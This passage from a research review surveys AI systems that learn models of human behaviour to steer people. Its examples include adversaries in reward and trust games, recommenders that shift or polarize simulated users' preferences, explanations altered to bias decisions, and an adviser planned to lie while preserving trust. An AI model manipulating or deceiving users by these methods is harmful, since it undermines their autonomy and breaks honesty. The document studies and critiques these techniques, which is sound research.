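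They then trained two adversaries that differed only in their goals. The one trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. With 209 participants, it earned significantly more than either random repayment or the other adversary. Its strategy resembles the introductory discount in the last section, but here software learned the strategy from data.

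The other adversary tried to make the two sides' total earnings equal. If the participant invests *x* units, the participant keeps 20 − *x* and the trustee receives 3*x*. Both end the round with the same amount if the trustee returns the fraction

(4*x* − 20) / 6*x*.

For an investment of 10, repaying a third leaves each side with 20. For an investment of 20, repaying half leaves each with 30. For investments below 5, the equalizing fraction is negative, so no repayment can close the gap. This adversary therefore also had a reason to build trust early, and it too made high repayments in the first rounds, when investments were low. With 155 participants, it produced a smaller difference in earnings than random repayment did.

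Both adversaries did only slightly worse with people than in simulation, even though the simulated follower for this game was a tiny network fitted to data from 232 people.

### Where the model runs out of data

The rangers had a problem with patrols unlike any they had tried. That problem is worse here because a good adversary tends to seek out situations that are rare in the training data. If the training schedules placed rewards at random, only about one session in 1,400 would open with five straight rewards on the target. An adversary that always opens this way relies on the model's prediction for a situation that almost never appeared in training. Reinforcement learning researchers call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

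The adversary's search for high scores makes these mistakes more harmful. If the model wrongly predicts that some strange sequence of rewards will make people very loyal, training will steer the adversary toward that sequence. Dezfouli and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using very small networks, with at most ten cells. They also suggest running the adversary on people, refitting the follower with the new data included, and repeating. They conjecture that this will often converge on the desired behaviour.

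Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), a team led from Google DeepMind, later did one iteration of this with a cooperative goal in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. Groups of four shared a pool of money. In each round, an allocator divided money from the pool among the players, and each player kept some and returned the rest, which grew by 40%. If players returned too little, the pool ran out.

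Koster and colleagues fitted simulated players to several hundred human games played under a range of allocation rules. They then trained an allocator to maximize the players' total earnings. In 40 new human groups, total earnings were about 150% greater than under the best of three simple rules. The simulated players had predicted the human results closely. They also predicted the effects of a rule that was not in their training data, probably in part because that data covered a variety of rules.

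The team then added 453 groups, including some that had played under the trained allocator, refitted the simulated players and trained a new allocator. The new allocator earned players more than the best simple rule, although players preferred the simple rule and found it fairer and easier to understand. When groups played three games in a row, their earnings under the new allocator rose from the first game to the third. They had no reason to resist it, since it was trained to increase their total earnings. The self-interested trustee might well do worse with people who had already played against it.

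More elaborate simulators can still differ greatly from people. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares simulated participants with published results on people. Where the human study found an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. For example, people's choices reversed when the same gamble was worded as a loss instead of a gain, but the simulated participants often preferred the certain option either way. A leader that used these simulations to plan would miss this way of influencing people. It would also overestimate how well other methods work, because the simulated effects were more often too large than too small.

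The natural check is to test on people whose data was not used to build the simulator, as Dezfouli and colleagues did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) recommends the same separation for simulated users of AI agents.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein had designed the 100-choice task for a public contest they announced in 2019. They wanted to know whether quantitative models steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. They called designers who use models "choice engineers" and those who use rules of thumb "choice architects". Teams could enter a static track, for schedules fixed in advance, or a dynamic track, for programs that react to each choice, and each track had its own winner.

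The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. They gave each person one schedule and assigned more people to the schedules that were doing well, so that the leading entries got the most precise scores.

The winning schedule in the static track was optimized for CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), a model designed by Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), it significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

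CATIE differs from Q-learning mainly in assuming that people look for patterns. Its contingent average is an option's average reward on earlier occasions that followed the same recent outcomes. If an option gives a reward on every third choice, a Q-learner's estimate stays near one third, while a contingent-average learner learns that a reward always follows two misses.

There is separate evidence that people learn this way. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017) analyses many experiments in which a risky option occasionally pays off. People are fairly likely to choose the option again immediately after a win, and least likely one choice later. The likelihood then rises for about 15 choices before it falls again. Q-learning predicts a rise after the win but no such wave. The paper attributes the wave partly to people trying to find patterns.

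### A rule based on regular patterns

The highest score in the competition came from a program in the dynamic track called RaCaS, short for Regularity as Carrot and Stick. Its designers had no fitted model of the follower. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe how it works. The target pays out in a regular pattern that gets slower and then faster:

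| Trials | The target pays on |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | every second choice of it |
| 12–25 | every third |
| 26–40 | every fourth |
| 41–60 | every fifth |
| 61–80 | every fourth |
| 81–100 | every third |

If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. Without this penalty, a participant who knew that the next two choices of the target would earn no reward could use those turns to explore. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the program makes rewards easier to get.

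RaCaS hides the unwanted rewards much as the trained adversary does. It places some of them on trials where the target also gives a reward, when a participant who keeps choosing the target expects a reward from it, and leaves the rest for the end of the session.

Two nearly identical versions of RaCaS scored 70.4% and 69.2%, averaging 69.8% across 262 participants. Those participants won about 25.4 rewards each, roughly what they would have won by choosing at random, while people under the other schedules averaged at least 28.6. RaCaS participants who split their choices fairly evenly won 28 and the rest won 24.6, partly because people who were still exploring near the end found the leftover rewards. The average participant's measured regret was still about zero, since always choosing the same option would have won at most 25 rewards.

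In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the designers recalls testing fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team built the program around that feeling and adjusted it in further trials with real people, without a learned model of the follower.

### Two readings of the result

The organizers and the RaCaS team drew different conclusions from the same contest. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organizers conclude that choice engineering was the most successful method and that quantitative models are ready to be used to shape behaviour. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues point out that a rule built on a qualitative idea got the top score, and argue that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete.

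The organizers' conclusion fits the static track, where a model-based schedule came first, but only narrowly. The RaCaS team also entered fixed schedules based on intuition, and the best scored about 64%, not significantly different from the winner. The university's statement that CATIE beat intuition may refer to the intuitive schedules as a group.

The comparison across the two tracks is less informative. Judging from the confidence intervals that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report, the CATIE schedule scored about 65%, some 5 points below RaCaS, but only RaCaS could react to each choice. In the 2019 simulations, that ability alone raised the score of a designer with the right model by 6 points. An adaptive program optimized for CATIE and tested on the same participants would have been a fairer comparison.

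The two winners, CATIE and RaCaS, are also more alike than the dispute suggests, because both assume that people search for patterns. The contest is better evidence against plain Q-learning as a model of people than for or against quantitative models in general.

The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained did not take part, but its 70% is almost the same as RaCaS's 69.8%. The task and pay were the same, and both samples came from Mechanical Turk, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two programs. The effect size reported for RaCaS implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the other group varied as much, samples of these sizes could not reliably distinguish two programs less than about 3.4 points apart.

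A network trained on hundreds of people's choices and a rule written by two doctoral students thus did about equally well. For this task, a leader didn't need a learned follower to reach 70%. But with a learned follower, Dezfouli and colleagues could apply the same method to errors and to trust without needing a new insight for each.

Both figures are probably below the maximum achievable. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues chose several of RaCaS's settings arbitrarily and expect that tuning would raise its score. The figures also don't transfer directly to an app, because the participants had no reason to prefer one square on a screen to another, and a bad choice could lose them at most a cent. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. After correction for publication bias, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations,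 compared with 1.16 for RaCaS.

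## Recommender systems and users who adapt to them

The reward schedules in the last section changed which square people chose, but probably not what they wanted. A recommender that serves someone for years may also change what that person wants. People develop new interests from what they see, and some interests earn the operator more than others.

### When changing a taste pays better than serving it

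Suppose an app shows a user one item in each of two periods and earns 1 for every click. The user clicks on local news 50% of the time and on celebrity gossip 30% of the time. Seeing gossip once gives this user a taste for it, so the chance of a click on gossip rises to 90%. (These numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Expected clicks, period 1 | Expected clicks, period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, then news | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
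| News, then gossip | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Gossip, then gossip | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A myopic recommender, which considers one period at a time, shows news twice. A recommender that plans over both periods shows gossip twice, losing 0.2 clicks in the first period to gain 0.4 in the second. It chooses this plan whenever it weights a later click at more than half of a present one. The instruction to maximize total clicks is enough to make the recommender change the user's taste, even if nobody intends it to.

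The plan works only if the model of the user is roughly right. If the true chance after seeing gossip is 60%, the gossip plan earns 0.9 instead of 1.2, and the operator would have done better with news.

Recommenders have traditionally optimized for the short term. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend toward optimizing long-term engagement, usually by reinforcement learning, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

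### Simulated recommenders that changed their users

Between 2020 and 2022, three teams built simulations to see whether recommenders would learn to do this. All the users were simulated, with tastes programmed to respond to what they saw.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a system scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. A myopic learner normally does not learn to change its users, because it is not rewarded for the later benefit. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive to change users hidden, and they ask what might reveal it.

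In their simplest test, a learner plays a game against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate had higher scores at selection, so they spread. With large populations, learners that were meant to maximize only their current reward often cooperated.

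Cooperation can also arise without selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learner that gave no weight to the future and was not part of a population still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate just after having cooperated, when rewards were high. Its value estimate for the current action therefore included the benefit of the previous one.

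The team's news recommender used a small neural network to predict clicks. Seeing an article on a topic always raised a user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training, with 20 copies and a selection step every 10 rounds, improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further. The user base typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred rounds.

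Some of this change would have happened anyway, since the simulated users changed under any recommender. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did above about 60% accuracy, and less below it. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner to a different group of users at every step, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

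Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a recommender a reason to plan ahead from the start. By their definition, a recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. The baseline is precise, but nobody can train a recommender in such a world outside a simulation.

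The simulated recommender suggested 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on the others 10% of the time. Each right-wing article made that user more likely, on average, to click on left-wing ones later, up to a cap of 75%. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing articles in the same way.

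The recommender was a Q-learner that saw only how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. For left-wing users, it learned a plan with three stages:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked.
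3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles to a user who now clicked on them more often.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarize the centrist user, and it showed that user content that matched their existing tastes. The same stages appeared with four users who were not in its training.

This strategy gained little. A simple alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had the best record, earned similar rewards. Suppose each of seven right-wing articles raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 5% of its current value (an invented rate). Showing the seven articles loses 2.1 expected clicks but raises that chance from 40% to about 56%, which adds 2.4 expected clicks over the last 15 suggestions. The operator gains about a third of a click overall,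 and the user becomes much more partisan. Even so, the recommender converged on much the same strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

### Predicting and penalizing preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues wanted operators to be able to predict such changes before deploying a recommender. Their method fits a learned follower to records of what past users saw and chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and an assumed choice rule turns these into a probability for each item on the screen. Training adjusts the network until those probabilities match the recorded choices. The operator can then simulate a new recommender step by step and see where the simulated users' preferences end up.

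The paper judges the result against two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, and the second is the preferences the user would have developed under a recommender that picks items at random. The paper treats the second as an approximation to the "natural" shifts discussed in the first section. For each baseline, it considers how much the user would have valued the same items with the baseline preferences.

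In the two-period example, the gossip plan gets 1.2 clicks from the user whose interests it changes. The original user would have given the same two items only 0.6 clicks, so the change in interests accounts for half the total. If the user's interest in gossip would have risen to 60% under random recommendations, the second baseline is 0.9 clicks, and only a quarter of the total counts as induced.

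The penalty adds these baseline scores to the recommender's objective. If the initial preferences are the only baseline and the two scores are weighted equally, the gossip plan scores 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 and the news plan scores 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0, so the recommender goes back to news.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences drifted toward whatever was convenient, given what they expected to see. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so the recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers fitted the model to 7,500 sessions of ten choices each. The table gives total engagement per session, measured by how well the chosen items matched each set of preferences. A negative score means a user with those preferences would have disliked the items.

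| Recommender | Trained on | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Simulated users | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | Simulated users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalized | Simulated users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-term | Fitted model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Long-term, penalized | Fitted model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

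The long-term recommender earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one by shifting users toward preferences that their earlier selves would not have shared. The myopic recommender also shifted users in this direction, but less. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by 30%, to slightly below the myopic recommender's level, which would matter to a company that depends on engagement.

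The last two rows show what an operator could achieve with only a fitted model. Without the penalty, training on the model kept about 40% of the gain over the myopic recommender. The model predicted this recommender's engagement, which earns the operator money, at 6.49, close to the true 6.40. But it put the score under natural preferences, which is meant to reveal harm, at 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. The model still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, so an operator could use it to choose between them but not to certify that either is safe.

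Neither baseline is ideal, because initial preferences have the drawback described in the first section and few people would want a random feed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty will sometimes block harmless changes. They chose a simulation in which manipulation increases the recommender's reward, and they expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways.

### When a recommender can control changing tastes

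The simulations were small enough for ordinary learning methods to find a profitable plan. Theorists have since studied under what conditions a recommender can reliably find such a plan when there are many items and the user's tastes are unknown.

In Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, a recommender shows a menu of *k* items in each round. The user picks one, with a probability proportional to the item's current score:

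chance of picking *i* = *fᵢ*(*v*) / (sum of *fⱼ*(*v*) over the items *j* on the menu).

Here *v* records each item's share of past choices, so every choice changes later scores. The recommender earns a reward that depends on the item picked, and these rewards can change from round to round.

Agarwal and Brown give an algorithm whose average shortfall shrinks toward zero when the recommender is measured against mixes of consumption it can reach from every possible history. If every item keeps enough minimum appeal, these include approximations to all sufficiently varied mixes. But no algorithm can always guarantee this against the best fixed rule for choosing menus, even with exact information about the user's tastes, because matching that rule later can require an early commitment that the recommender cannot undo.

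A long memory makes such commitments hard to undo. As with the mean-based learners in the section on repeated play, old choices count as much as new ones, so each large shift takes longer than the one before. A recommender that had to shift some item's share by at least 50 percentage points 50 times to learn how the user reacts would need more than 600 million rounds. Agarwal and Brown see this as an argument for varied recommendations, which keep users away from "rabbit holes" that are hard to draw them back from.

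Users whose preferences depend mostly on their recent choices are easier to influence. Agarwal and Brown (2023), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, studied such users and found that a recommender can approach almost any mix of choices, including one dominated by a single item, if each item's score stays roughly proportional to its share of the user's remembered choices.

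Suppose a user's recent history is split equally among four topics, and each menu offers two of them. If the topics' scores were fixed and equal, no topic could get more than half the choices, even if it appeared on every menu. If each score instead equals the topic's share of recent history, the recommender can exceed that limit by putting the topic it wants to promote on every menu, always next to one of the least familiar topics. As the user chooses the promoted topic, its share of recent history grows, which makes the user more likely to choose it again.

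| Favourite's share of recent history | Each other topic's share | Chance that the user picks the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 75% |
| 75% | 8.3% | 90% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 96% |

One of Agarwal and Brown's algorithms treats each item in turn as the favourite for a long period and learns which one yields the highest reward, without fitting a model of the user's tastes.

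Brown and colleagues treat such problems as control problems. As described in the section on repeated play, the leader does well if it can move the follower's behaviour to any nearby point in one round. They also show that a condition close to this one is necessary, because if the follower's behaviour keeps jumping away from some region whatever the leader does, then for some payoffs the leader falls short of the best fixed target by a constant amount per round. Outside disturbances, such as a friend's suggestion or a news event, add losses in proportion to their total size.

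### When steering preferences is hard

Tastes that follow familiarity are a simple case. For arbitrary tastes, suppose the rewards never change and the recommender has a complete description of how the user's scores depend on history. The task is to find the highest-reward mix of choices that can sustain itself, meaning that a user whose history has that mix can be led to keep choosing it. Agarwal and Brown proved that no fast algorithm can even approximate the reward of the best such mix, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

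The proof uses the Independent Set problem from the section on repeated play. Every item except one represents a point in a network, and only the remaining item is profitable. The user's history represents a proposed set of points. If the set is independent, meaning that no two of its points are linked, the profitable item's score grows with the size of the set. To make the user want that item as much as possible, the recommender has to find the largest independent set.

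A second result, from Agarwal and Brown, doesn't depend on any assumption about NP. If the user's memory is very short, tastes can differ completely from one recent history to the next, and the recommender has to learn the right menu for each. With *n* items, there can be about *n*^(log *n*) histories. They showed that, for some tastes, any algorithm loses a fixed amount per round until it has played about *n*^(log *n*) rounds.

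Nobody's tastes encode a network puzzle, and if familiarity even roughly increases liking, the easy case applies. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a standard algorithm with no information about politics also steered left-wing and right-wing users easily.

### Users who click with the algorithm in mind

So far the user has only reacted to recommendations. But many people know that a platform learns from their clicks, and they choose some clicks to influence later recommendations. Someone might skip a song they like because they worry that the platform would otherwise recommend too many similar ones. In that case the user moves first and the recommender responds.

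Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether users adapt their behaviour to a recommendation algorithm, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay songs. The software drew the songs at random throughout, so any difference in behaviour came from what people believed about the algorithm.

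The researchers varied two beliefs independently. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end and told the rest that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave a third group no new information.

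People who thought that likes and dislikes mattered used them 1.9 times as much as those who thought listening time mattered. Expecting personal recommendations also changed almost every measure of behaviour. The effects were not confined to young or very active users. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they definitely adapted their behaviour to the recommender on real platforms. Some said they kept separate accounts for different moods or browsed in private mode.

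If people respond to information about the algorithm in order to get better recommendations, the information should have more effect on people who expect recommendations than on those who don't. Cen and colleagues found no significant difference in its effect on the two groups. They suggest that people may plan ahead out of habit even when nothing is at stake, and they argue that a wish to please the experimenters cannot be the main explanation. The experiment clearly shows that beliefs about an algorithm change behaviour, but it is less clear how much of the change is due to planning.

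Clicks recorded under one algorithm can mislead an operator about how users will behave under another. A model fitted to users who believe that likes shape their recommendations will mispredict the same users once they think listening time does. Unlike the attackers who faked their payoffs, these users are mostly trying to help the system find what they want.

Some users try to change what other people see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Fans and activists sometimes organize large campaigns of this kind to promote authors they believe an algorithm is suppressing.

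The paper explains why it can work. Many recommenders summarize everyone's ratings by a few strong patterns and discard the weak ones. Suppose 90 readers give book A a rating of 1, and 10 other readers give book B a rating of 1. Each pattern's strength here is the square root of its number of readers, which is about 9.5 for A and 3.2 for B. A system that discards patterns weaker than 4 drops B's pattern and recommends A to everybody. If 10 of A's readers also give B a rating of 0.9, the weaker pattern's strength rises to 4.1 and the system keeps it. The system then recommends B to B's original readers and still recommends A to the 10 who helped them.

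Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea on records from the book site Goodreads, using a language model trained to recommend books. They altered the records so that most mainstream readers appeared to promote ten niche authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved, and overall accuracy hardly changed. In their theory, an effective campaign of this kind also benefits the platform, whether it values accuracy or engagement.

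### How far ahead a user has to plan

Users who train a feed for their own benefit must turn down things they would enjoy now. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how patient a user has to be for this to be worthwhile.

The model splits the user into a deliberate part, which decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive part, which decides how long to stay. Tempting items hold the user longer, so a platform that maximizes engagement prefers them, but valuable items are worth more to the user (*r*(valuable) > *r*(tempting)). The user leads by committing to how often to open each kind, and the algorithm responds with the recommendations that maximize engagement.

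Suppose the valuable item is worth 10 and the tempting one 8, and most other users prefer the tempting kind, so the algorithm shows it by default. A user who always accepts gets 8 every time. A user who refuses gets nothing once, and then 10 every time after the algorithm has adjusted. If the user values each later step at a fraction *γ* of the one before, refusing is better when 10*γ* is more than 8, so *γ* must exceed 0.8. Shirali expresses this patience as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), and the general condition is

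horizon > *r*(valuable) / (*r*(valuable) − *r*(tempting)).

In the example, a user who looks fewer than five recommendations ahead will keep accepting the tempting items and lose 2 on every recommendation, despite formally leading the game.

A signal that takes the user a little effort can shorten the required horizon. Suppose the platform adds a "not interested" button, and the effort of clicking it lowers the user's payoff by 1. Because the click identifies the user, the user no longer has to refuse the tempting item every time. The user can open it sometimes, as long as it brings the platform less engagement on average than the valuable item would. If tempting items hold attention twice as long, the user can open them just under half the time. The step on which the user signals is then worth about 4 − 1 = 3 instead of 0, and the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5.

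| Value of the tempting item (the valuable one is worth 10) | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 12.5 |

The burden is greatest when the two items are almost equally good, which is also when the user has the least to lose from each recommendation. These small losses can still add up for someone who uses the app every day.

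If enough people share a user's considered interests, they can steer the algorithm as a group, however patient or impatient they are. A user with unusual tastes has to do more of the steering alone.

Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. Real users are often still finding out what they like, and their experiments can mislead a system that learns from them too early. Donahue and colleagues designed learning algorithms for this situation. The leader waits until the follower's choices have partly settled before learning from them.

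### Clicking less to limit drift

A user who can't retrain the feed can still use it less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who cut back when they notice that their opinions have moved. An opinion is a number from −1 to 1. After a click, the new opinion is a weighted average of three things:

*α* × original opinion + *β* × friends' average opinion + (1 − *α* − *β*) × recommended content.

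If a user doesn't click, the last term drops out and the other two weights increase to compensate. Reactive users start with some probability of clicking and divide it by a fixed number whenever their opinion is further from their original opinion than they will tolerate.

Suppose *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.25, a user and all their friends start at 0, and the platform always recommends content at 1. If everyone always clicks, their opinions settle at one third. If the user stops clicking while the friends continue, the user's opinion settles at one ninth. Not clicking removes two thirds of the user's drift, and the rest comes from the friends' influence.

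Mollabagher and Naghizadeh proved that if the recommendations and the friends' opinions are far enough from the user's original opinion, a reactive user's click probability falls to zero in the long run. Whether it is worthwhile to stop clicking depends on how much the user enjoys the content. In their model, a user gives weight *λ* to enjoyment and 1 − *λ* to staying close to the original opinion. In the isolated version of the example, with no friends and *β* as the weight on the user's own last opinion, always clicking leads again to an opinion of one third. If enjoyment is 1 minus the distance between opinion and content, it is also one third per click. It is then better in the long run to stop clicking whenever *λ* is below one half.

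A platform that knew the user's tolerance could avoid losing the clicks. In the isolated example, drift settles at a third of the recommendation's distance from the original opinion. If the user tolerates a drift of just under 0.2, content at 0.59 never triggers a cutback, and the user keeps clicking even though their opinion has moved as far as they will accept. This is the same tactic as stopping just short of a tie in the small game, and it fails in the same way if the platform overestimates the tolerance.

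### Evidence from real platforms

The simulations show that recommenders can learn to change users' tastes when those tastes respond as the programmers specified, but not how often this happens on real platforms. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that no one had yet measured the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice. The Google experiment in the first section measured clicks, but not whether people's preferences later changed.

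Kasirzadeh and Evans based their simulated users on a 2018 field study by Christopher Bail and co-authors, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization. The study gives some support to the assumption that real users react this way, but it doesn't show that any deployed recommender has found this reaction or benefited from it.

The most direct test of whether recommenders change users' preferences is to assign people at random to different feeds and compare their preferences later. Finding no average difference would be evidence against a large common shift over the period studied, but weaker evidence against steering that pushes people in different directions, as the simulated recommender did with its left-wing and right-wing users. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite a model by Lanzetti and co-authors in which recommendations influence every individual's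 opinion while the population's distribution of opinions can stay the same. To detect this kind of influence, researchers would have to follow individuals and compare each person with a prediction of how they would have changed without the recommendations.

Researchers can also mistake a change in who uses a platform for a change in users' tastes. If half of 100 users like gossip and 25 of the others leave, the share who like gossip rises from 50% to 67%, even though nobody's tastes have changed. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, such departures were one of the two ways the user base became easier to predict. An experiment therefore has to keep measuring the people who quit.

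Clicks are a poor measure of preferences because people adjust what they click to influence what the algorithm shows them. Researchers could instead ask people what they prefer, or offer them choices outside the feed that won't affect later recommendations.

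## AI assistants that learn how their users respond

A recommender influences people mainly through what it shows them. An AI assistant can also give advice and reasons for it, and the person decides how much to rely on them. To steer that decision, the leader needs a learned model of the follower that predicts reliance. Two research teams have fitted such models and used them on real people. Developers of commercial assistants can unintentionally produce something similar by training on users' approval.

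### Explanations altered to move a decision

Many AI decision aids show a prediction together with an explanation, which scores each feature of the case by how strongly it pushed the prediction one way or the other. LIME and SHAP are two standard programs for computing these scores. In 2024, Li and Yin, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked whether someone who can't change the prediction could still steer people by changing the scores. Their method has three steps:

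1. Collect decisions from 272 people, who each judged 15 cases with the help of an AI prediction and an explanation.
2. Fit a small neural network *H* that predicts a person's decision from the case *x*, the AI's prediction *m* and the explanation *e*.
3. For each new case, search for the explanation *e*′ that makes the target decision most likely according to *H*, subject to sign(Σ*e*′ᵢ) = sign(*m*).

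The constraint in step 3 requires the altered scores to still add up in favour of the AI's prediction. In an invented example, the AI predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000 a year, and the original scores are +0.5 for education, +0.2 for working hours and −0.1 for age. An attacker who wants people to doubt the prediction could show +0.2, −0.3 and +0.2 instead. The total is still positive, but the case for a high income now looks weak.

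| Task | AI's accuracy | Accuracy of *H* | People shown harmful explanations | People shown helpful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 76% | 74% | 82 | 77 |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | 79% | 92 | 84 |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | 65% | 71 | 69 |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 76% | 65 | 46 |

Another 603 people saw ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations.

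The harmful explanations were meant to bias people's judgments against particular groups, for example by leading them to judge that women earn less than men and that Black defendants will reoffend. Li and Yin compared people's error rates across the groups. Harmful explanations significantly widened the gap in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, and the gap in false negatives in the bias task. The effect in the toxicity task was only marginally significant. Li and Yin chart the sizes of these effects but don't give the numbers.

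The helpful explanations were meant to steer people toward the answers of a method that combines a person's independent judgement with the AI's prediction, which was generally more accurate than either alone. These explanations significantly raised people's accuracy in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

The bias task had the least accurate behaviour model, yet it gave the strongest statistical evidence of harm. A leader can influence people without predicting every decision correctly, as long as the altered explanations push them in the intended direction on average.

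Participants also rated the explanations for qualities such as transparency and usefulness. The altered explanations were rated about the same as the ordinary ones, except that people in the toxicity task trusted the AI less with harmful explanations than with LIME. Each person saw only one kind of explanation and the survey didn't ask about tampering, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of whether people could have spotted it. Checking the scores against the predictions would also have done little to reveal tampering, because the harmful scores agreed with the predictions about as well as LIME's did. But the altered scores misdescribe the AI model, so an inspector with access to the model could compute new explanations and compare them with the altered ones.

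### An adviser that plans over trust

An adviser that works with the same people repeatedly has to consider their trust, because each mistake they discover reduces its later influence. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 25 teams of three university students, who played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI adviser.

In each round, the players answered alone, saw the adviser's answer, talked it over and divided influence points among themselves and the adviser. The team's score was the number of points it gave to those who were right. For the first ten rounds, the adviser was honest and 75% accurate. For the last 15, unknown to the players, it tried to lower the team's score. A planning algorithm weighed the immediate damage from a wrong answer against the influence the adviser would lose by giving it.

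The researchers compared two models of the follower. The cognitive model came from earlier research on trust in robots, and its average level of trust in a teammate is

(1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ) / (2 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ + *w*_f*n*_f),

where *n*ₛ and *n*_f count the teammate's right and wrong answers and the weights *w* measure how much each kind matters to the player. If both weights are 1, a teammate with eight right answers and two wrong ones has a trust level of 75%, and another wrong answer lowers it to 69%. The model then rescales these levels so that each player's trust adds up to 1. The machine-learned model was a small neural network that predicted the division of points from the round number, who was right, and the results of the last five rounds.

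| | Cognitive model | Machine-learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Teams attacked | 12 | 13 |
| Error in predicting the division of points | Larger than if it had assumed equal shares | Smallest of the three |
| How far the adviser planned ahead | Whole game | Five rounds |
| Fall in score from the honest rounds | Not significant (*p* = 0.12) | Significant (*p* < 0.01) |

Teams also scored significantly lower against the machine-learned attacker than against the cognitive one. The machine-learned attacker had the more accurate follower model, although it planned less far ahead. The follower model may not fully explain the difference, because the advisers also had different objectives. One minimized the team's score, while the other maximized the loss compared with having no adviser, with an added term that accounted for its mix of right and wrong answers. Musaffar and colleagues also didn't test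 an adviser that gave wrong answers without planning, so part of the damage may have come simply from worse advice.

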